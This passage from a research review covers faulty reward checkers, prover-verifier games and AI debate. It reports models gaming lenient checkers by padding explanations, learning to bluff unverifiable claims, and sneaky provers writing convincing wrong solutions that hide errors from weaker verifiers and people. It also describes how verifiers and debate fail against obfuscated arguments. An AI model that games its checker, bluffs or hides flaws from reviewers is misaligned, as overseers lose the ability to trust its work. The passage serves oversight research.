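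The number of problems that share a mistake also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate was the same in every run. Before training, about 13% of the answers it accepted were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected each wrong answer on many other problems and the model learned to avoid it everywhere. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, though runs varied widely and the median run finished slightly below its starting point. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

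### Computing the true reasons for a decision

To study how a faulty checker affects reasoning, researchers need to know how good each piece of reasoning is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute this exactly. An access-control system applies a list of rules to allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. In the paper's version, each request has ten features, including the user's role and the destination, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A program can apply the rules to all of them and work out which features settled any decision.

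Suppose the only rule stops interns from sending anything to a public website, and the system blocks a request under that rule. The sender's role and the destination together determine the decision, because the request stays blocked whatever values the other eight features take, but neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set of features a *minimal sufficient reason*, meaning that the set determines the decision and no smaller part of it would.

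The policy's job is to explain the decision in two to four sentences, and a program lists the features it mentions. Precision, P, is the share of those features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward combines them as

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

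The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty checker. The outcome-only checker checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency checker measures how often the decision would stay the same if the mentioned features were fixed and the rest varied. The recall-only checker does not measure precision. For the table, we assume that one role in four is "intern" and one destination in four is public.

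| Features mentioned | Exact reward | Outcome only | Sufficiency | Recall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and destination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Role only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two that played no part | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The sufficiency and recall-only checkers notice a missing reason but not a superfluous one, so mentioning everything is always safe.

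The other four checkers had less drastic faults. One misread each feature at random, one could not distinguish related features, and one used a list of rules with one missing. The last used a language model to pick out the features.

### What the policy learned from each checker

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker and also computed the exact reward of every explanation. They tested the trained models on 96 decisions under rules not seen in training. The model's faithfulness, meaning its average exact reward, was 0.731 before training. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of about 0.87.

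Under the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late example mentioned eight features, only three of which mattered, and received a perfect 1.00 from the checker but 0.55 from the exact reward. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. The recall-only checker led to the same behaviour, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

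The outcome-only checker failed differently, by giving the policy almost no training signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the policy did not have to game the checker to score well. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts in a group got the same score, and the policy learned nothing from them. Faithfulness drifted to 0.714.

### Auditing a checker before training

The researchers also wanted to predict these results without training anything. They wrote explanations for 60 decisions, some faithful, some padded, some incomplete and some irrelevant. They then measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. A coin flip would have a selection error of 0.5. They also recorded the average difference between the checker's score and the true score, which is positive for a lenient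 checker and negative for a strict one.

| Checker | Selection error | Average difference | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random misreading, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
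| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random misreading, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

Every checker with a selection error of 0.09 or less improved the policy, and every checker at 0.19 or above made it worse. The size of the scoring error mattered much less. By the end of training, the checker with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, but it still ranked most of them correctly, and the policy did about as well as one trained with the exact reward.

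Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results as

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the faithfulness lost compared with training on the exact reward, *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps that changed the policy. They estimate β at 1.81 for lenient checkers and 0.77 for strict ones, and conclude that leniency does 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. For the first sufficiency run, 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 gives 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. But they fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and the table suggests a smaller difference. The sufficiency, recall-only and 15% misreading checkers have nearly the same selection error and did nearly the same damage. The lenient ones come out worse in the formula because they did that damage in about half as many updates.

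The clearer difference is in what an overseer would see. Under random misreading, the checker scored the policy lower than it deserved, which would at least prompt someone to investigate. The sufficiency checker gave the explanations near-perfect scores while they were getting worse.

### Which results held up

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, two models and several training set-ups, and recorded most of their predictions in advance. Nine predictions held and six failed. The sufficiency checker caused a loss in all ten repeat comparisons, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Differences in the number of trained parameters and numerical precision did not explain the gap.

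The repeat runs give better evidence that lenient errors do more damage. With matched set-ups, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with the sufficiency checker, and 0.122 with the recall-only checker. Random misreading at 15%, with a similar selection error, did only 0.018 and 0.012 of damage. The estimated ratio of lenient to strict damage was 3.2, but its interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

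A summary score can easily hide padding. In a test on real access rules, the model trained on the sufficiency checker still mentioned almost everything, and its precision was among the lowest of the six models compared. Yet it had the highest average F₁, 0.779, although the intervals for all six overlapped.

The audit needs no training run, but it has a more basic limitation. Someone must know the true quality of the sample explanations, and in the hardest cases overseers don't. The audit can also find only the faults that the samples expose, so the sufficiency checker would have looked much safer if the researchers had left out the padded explanations. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes generating test cases to find a checker's faults before training, likewise cautions that a false-acceptance rate of zero applies only to the cases generated. Li and colleagues suggest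 looking first for wrong answers that the model already gives to many different problems. In their experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Paying for a claim without proof

Sometimes the leniency is hard to avoid. For example, no number of tests can show that a program is right on every input, though one test can show that it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked what happens when training has to reward claims that can be disproved but not proved by testing.

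In the coding task, a model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give a *certificate*, here an input on which the program fails. The model gets a reward of *r* if the certificate works and nothing if it doesn't. If it says "correct", it always gets *b*, which may be smaller or larger than *r*, because the checker can't verify that answer. The model therefore gets *b* even when it calls a buggy program correct.

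Let *p* be the model's chance of producing a valid certificate when it tries. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*. If *k* of the *n* answers in a training group are bluffs, the average bluff beats the group's mean reward by

((n − k)/n) × (b − pr),

so training favours bluffing when *b* is greater than *pr*, and honesty when

pr/b > 1.

For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, *p* was 0.735 and the researchers set *b* at 0.3, so *r* had to exceed about 0.41. They tested the rule in seven conditions: two coding models, four versions of a logic task, and school mathematics problems on which a model could always earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know". No run with *pr/b* above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible.

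The model also stayed honest in some runs where *pr/b* started slightly below 1, because *p* can change during training. A checker that rewards only valid certificates makes the model better at producing them, but the share of bluffs grows at the same time. If *pr/b* passes 1 while the model still makes honest attempts, honesty can recover. If the model stops making honest attempts first, it can no longer get better at them.

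Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a lottery. It rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the starting model would have earned the reward from the real checker, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start. On the logic task, the model judged whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, and an unproved "yes" earned a reward. With *pr/b* starting at 0.95, honesty in all four runs with the real checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Honesty in all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the checked runs, *p* had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised *pr/b* to about 1.06.

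The same model can therefore become honest or learn to bluff depending on how well it produces certificates. On a harder version of the logic task, the researchers first trained a model by rewarding only valid certificates, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then began rewarding bluffs as well. This model stayed honest in 78–82% of cases across three runs, while the model without that practice ended at 20–47%. The practice had other effects, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

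One of those other effects involves cases where the unproved claim is true. Rewarding a model for calling correct programs correct also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct. The fuller rule is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where *p̃* is the success rate on cases where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the strength of this extra pull towards bluffing. The pull fades once the model reliably recognises the correct programs. Until then, a run can get worse even with *pr/b* above 1. At 1.25, the coding model's share of bugs reported fell from 66% to zero before climbing back to 39% by the end of training.

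A larger reward for certificates can also make models worse at recognizing correct programs. With *pr/b* at 3, the two coding models reported most bugs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. At 2, they did about as well on correct programs as before training. Where both verdicts can have a certificate, as in the logic task, rewarding only certificates can avoid this problem. Runs with such a reward stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

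One model's internal activity gives some support for the word "bluffing". Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to separate true claims from false ones on the logic task. After honesty had collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92–99% of the time, so the activations still carried the distinction even though the model's answers no longer reflected it.

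### How far the results carry

All of these experiments used small models. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model above 4 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion, with only one run for each coding condition. The broader literature also covers a limited range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi found that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few went above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable leniency during training.

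The rule that *pr* must exceed *b* follows from how the training method compares rewards, so it is more likely to carry over to other settings than any measured loss of accuracy. But *p* will differ for every model and task, and a version of the method that rescales rewards within each group would change the threshold.

It is less clear whether more capable models will exploit more mistakes. Greater skill increases the reward from honest work, which is why the better certificate-makers bluffed less. But it also makes exploits easier to find. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy cannot exploit a faulty checker if it is too weak to produce the behaviour the checker rewards. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one model more preparation before training, the damage from the sufficiency checker rose from 0.017 to 0.087, which hints at this second effect, though the difference is only about 1.4 standard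 errors. The net effect probably depends on whether the extra skill helps more with the task or with exploiting the checker.

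## Can a model be trained to write reasoning that a weaker checker can follow?

Most of the checkers described so far stayed fixed while a policy learned to exploit them. A *prover-verifier game* trains the checker as well as the policy. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Ideally, the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can check.

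### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts with yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" but for misleading it when the correct answer is "no", so the verifier can rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

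In one experiment, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue cells containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to show it where to look. The trained prover pointed to the plus when it was the right colour. Otherwise it pointed to the most similar patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

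Whether the game leads to such a protocol depends on the order of moves. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can learn to interpret whatever it sends, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose to give the right answer and never learns to check a message. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question. The stable outcomes are then exactly those in which the verifier is complete and sound. But the proof assumes that at least one strategy open to the verifier has both properties, so the game can't help a verifier that is too weak to have one.

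High accuracy during training doesn't show that the verifier is checking anything, because it may have learned to recognise some habit of the prover's that goes with false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. In the plus-sign task, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with an always cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper calls these figures precision, but precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim, so they appear to be rejection rates.)

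### One round of training

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the game with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The two models trained on separate halves of the problems. Each round had two phases.

The verifier trains first. It starts from its original weights and compares solutions to the same problem, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. If it gives them the scores V₊ and V₋, training minimises

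−log σ(V₊ − V₋),

where σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. In the first round the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from all the earlier provers, so the verifier learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessors.

The prover then trains against the new verifier. The prover is a single model, and a prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in the *sneaky* role, with incorrect ones. The training procedure takes a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is this difference when it fits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. A solution that scores at or below average gets −1. The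 table applies this rule to four invented scores.

| Solution | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover earns less reward here for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow than for a convincing wrong one. In the theory, any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that followed the theory, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover had written a solution instead of checking the mathematics. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart almost perfectly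 by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last. With the alternative reward, they stayed easy to tell apart.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the project, gives examples of how the deception changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied five by nine to get 36. A later one made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, but it set up the problem wrongly by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

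### Robustness, readability and the legibility tax

The game increased the number of training steps an attacker needed to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers, using three rewards, to attack the verifiers from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4, counting from 0. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover of equal size can more easily simulate its mistakes. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. The researchers describe their attacks as far from complete, so a verifier that withstood them may still have exploitable faults.

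The study also tested whether people could follow the solutions. Seventy-five hired readers had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and made 15,983 judgments in all. A prover trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem several ways in one response, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. According to OpenAI, readers made nearly twice as many errors on such highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Solutions from the final helpful prover were as easy to judge as those from the model before training, and more of them were correct.

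But the helpful prover kept only about half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This comparison may exaggerate the tax, since developers could have stopped the correctness training earlier, while the model's solutions were still readable.

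The evidence on deception is weaker. Readers became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that errors hidden from a small model are also harder for people to see. This result comes from a pilot study with ten readers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The main study used only solutions from the helpful prover and the models it was compared with, so it measures how well people judge an honest model's work, including its natural mistakes, but not how well they judge the work of a model trained to fool them.

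The game also needs problems with known answers, because a program decides which solutions are correct by checking only the final answer. The program marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel, and the verifier learns to accept such solutions.

### Letting one model solve and another explain

A prover in this game must work out the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two tasks, and Kim and Lee built a game that does this. They first train a *solver* only to reach correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer and make it convincing. The sneaky translator has the right answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. As before, the verifier learns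 to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Their proof assumes that some verifier classifies every solution perfectly. This is a strong assumption for a checker that is supposed to need help, because such a verifier could recognise a right answer without seeing an argument for it.

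The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A version of the older game, with one model doing both jobs, reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model may also have scored low because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee report that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more reliably.

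A translation can also hide a flaw in the original. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of translations met that standard. The steps don't have to match. In the earlier example of a £40 coat with 25% off and then 10% tax on the reduced price, the flawed solution charged tax on the full price and reached £34 instead of £33. A faithful translation also has to reach £34. It could say that the shop takes off 25% and adds back 10%, so the customer pays 85% of £40. This is neater than the original, but it omits the line that showed the mistake.

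The reward does little to discourage this. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average for its group loses its normalised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in groups of four. One that scores below average loses 2, so a translation that scores badly because it makes the flaw obvious gets the lowest reward available. Hiding the flaw does no harm if the verifier is sound, because the verifier rejects the wrong answer anyway. If the verifier is unsound, the reader sees a polished argument instead of working that might have revealed the problem. When the solver is right for bad reasons, the translator may supply good ones, which confirm the answer but show nothing about how the solver works.

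### Checking whether reported faults exist

Proofs have no final answer for a program to compare, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do this for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, training rewarded it for a properly formatted review whose grade *s′* was close to the grade *s* from a human expert:

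reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

During training, the verifier is itself a policy and can game this reward. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier gets the full reward for answering 0, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Readers who rely on its review would then look for errors in the wrong places, and a prover would change steps that were sound.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the named faults are real and whether they justify the grade. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct grade supported by invented faults can receive no reward. The average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. The same meta-verifier shaped the reward and gave these ratings, so the verifier may to some degree have learned to write reviews that this meta-verifier rates highly. The meta-verifier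 also targets invented faults, not overlooked ones, so a verifier that misses a real error still depends on the expert's grade for correction.

The prover then trained on the verifier's grades. Asked to assess its own proofs, it had tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore included a self-assessment:

reward = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where *s* is now the verifier's grade, *s′* the prover's own grade and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of its self-review. A worthless proof earns nothing if the prover calls it perfect and up to 0.24 if it admits the flaw. But the prover earns this share by agreeing with the verifier, which may be wrong. If *m* is the same either way, admitting a fatal flaw pays better than denying it only when the verifier is more likely than not to notice it.

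As the prover improved, people took longer to label its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every reported fault. A proof received a low grade if enough reviews reported confirmed faults, and full marks if none did. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two training rounds, and its grades agreed well with experts' in spot checks. It works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. But if every review misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

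For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, reviewed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, and the fully correct ones had all passed their 64 reviews. The experts' grades are good evidence that the prover, which had trained against this verifier, had learned more than how to pass its reviews. But twenty complete solutions are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass.

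### When repeated questioning gives soundness

Reviewing a proof 64 times, or questioning a prover for many rounds, seems to promise a tiny error rate, because the bound *q*ᵀ from interactive proofs shrinks with every round. To see when that bound holds, write a false claim's chance of passing all *T* rounds as

Pr(pass 1) × Pr(pass 2, having passed 1) × … × Pr(pass T, having passed all the others).

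The product is at most *q*ᵀ if every factor is at most *q*. The rounds don't have to be independent, but the bound *q* must hold for a claim that has already survived earlier questions.

Recurring errors break this condition. Suppose a verifier can never detect 20% of false claims, whatever it asks, and each of the others has a 37.5% chance of passing each round. On average, a false claim then has a 50% chance of passing the first round and just over a 20% chance of passing ten rounds. The chance of passing ten rounds would be only 0.1% if every round were an independent 50% chance. But the verifier removes many of the detectable claims early, so the chance that a surviving claim passes rises to 62.5% in the second round and 77.5% in the third. Training a prover against this verifier would favour the undetectable claims. The 64 proof reviews have the same weakness if there is a kind of error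 that the model never notices.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a stopping rule for a person who questions a model and may also make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check performed correctly, and *c* the chance that the person performs it correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim gets through with probability at most

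q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so it can't rise on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ at 0.05, the reviewer accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, no matter how the prover adapts its answers. As before, *q* and *c* must hold after every possible conversation, including one where the prover presents accurate information in a confusing way. The 5% limit covers only a single review of one fixed claim, while a policy in training can submit thousands of claims.

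Making new random choices for each check can guarantee *q*. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The reviewer picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If any entry of C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. The model can't tailor an error to evade the check, because the reviewer draws a new *t* for every round after the claim is fixed. With assumed rates of human error, five such checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91% of the time.

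Other tasks offer much weaker checks. To review a conference schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser might test one at random in each round. If the schedule has a single conflict, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, reaching the 5% target takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only one question in five is drawn at random and the rest follow the conversation. The chance of making no mistake in 332 checks is less than one in a trillion, so the rule would give almost no assurance of accepting a correct schedule. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. The 90% figure is an assumption, since the researchers have not tested the rule on people.

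When a language model asks the questions, nothing guarantees *q*. In *Trust but Verify*, the prover supported its answer with three to five smaller claims, and the verifier challenged the weakest one until it accepted or rejected the answer. The table shows how often verifiers accepted a first answer that the prover never changed. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

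| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the second set, the Claude pair that had done well on the first accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The stronger pair still accepted right answers more often, but it also accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

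In another test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong option on each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be chance. Both rates are below the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, although that figure is based on only 47 wrong answers. Honest mistakes probably occur mostly on questions that Haiku can't answer either, whereas the assigned wrong answers also covered easy questions. Neither test trained Sonnet to convince Haiku, so they are weak evidence about a prover that has learned which claims Haiku misses.

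## When can an honest debater expose a false argument at reasonable cost?

A weak model that questions a stronger one may not know what to ask, so *debate* gives the questioning to a second model as capable as the first. A proposer defends an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer decides who won. The critic makes gaming harder only if it can find the fault with a feasible amount of work, so most of the theory of debate is about how much work it takes to refute a false argument.

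### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other in this game and rewarding whichever one the judge prefers. They argued that a dispute over an enormous calculation can be narrowed to a dispute over one small step. One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which works the same way on a small scale.

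Suppose Alice, the proposer, says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split the range and give a count for each half, so she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob, the critic, points to the upper one. Alice splits again and says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to 13–16, then to 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to add a few pairs of counts and test one number. For a range up to a trillion, the debate would need only about 40 splits.

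Irving and colleagues proved a general version. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's verdict, where *H* is a calculation whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

meaning that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further reply (x₂), and so on until the judge rules for her. With perfect players and enough turns, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge's reading needn't be long either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) puts it at about log *n* bits of the transcript, where *n* is the size of the question.

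The debaters do most of the computation, and the theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know how many primes a half really contains to point out that Alice's count for it is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. If *n* is 200, the debate would last about 200 rounds, but Bob would need around 10³⁰ steps. Alice would need almost none, because she only has to invent counts that add up.

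### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

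They had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, false arguments whose flaw neither side can find efficiently, even though both know there is one. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Bob can show with a standard test that it isn't prime. Alice claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these reasons must be false, but Bob can't say which without learning something about the factors, and finding those is famously hard.

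Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain why a flaw in his own proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Their physics debates, on questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, were harder to dismiss. A dishonest debater could start from the wrong answer and pick a subclaim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong. After several rounds, the debater had collected plausible assumptions, some of them false, that together implied the wrong answer. The opponent could not tell which branch contained the mistake.

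Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the honest trees already had about 30 nodes with less than half of each tree expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement on any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often needed at least 99% confidence to rule for the honest side. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says must be wrong somewhere.

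Checking steps at random works only if a false conclusion requires many false steps. A few random checks will probably miss one false step among 1,000, just as they would probably miss the single conflict in the conference schedule. But if the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of those steps are false, 22 random checks will find a false step about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were small or robust, meaning that a few false steps couldn't make the conclusion false, and that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

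### Writing out the whole argument

Requiring Alice to write out every step can stop her from hiding a flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that do this. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with *T*. For a legal contract, Bob would check each step against his own prediction of what people would say, and a person would have to judge only the step he disputed.

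Human judgments vary, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, and a random draw determines the answer that the rest of the argument uses. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute her probability. The judge then collects repeated human judgments of that step and compares their average with her stated probability.

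The number of judgments is constant, but it can be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with explicit constants. The judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where *d* is at least 150K and *K* measures how strongly errors in individual steps can affect the result. Even if *K* is 1, one disputed human judgment would take tens of millions of samples. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

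The more basic difficulty is writing out the argument. A model may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that relies on concepts people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may then be too long for the model to produce. In the coding case, Alice would have to document how and why every part of a program works and answer every plausible objection. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided this by expanding only the parts in dispute.

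### Asking the critic for probabilities

A code reviewer often can't find the bug in a messy program but can tell that one is likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a recursive protocol that lets the critic win with this kind of knowledge. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
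2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into *q* subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
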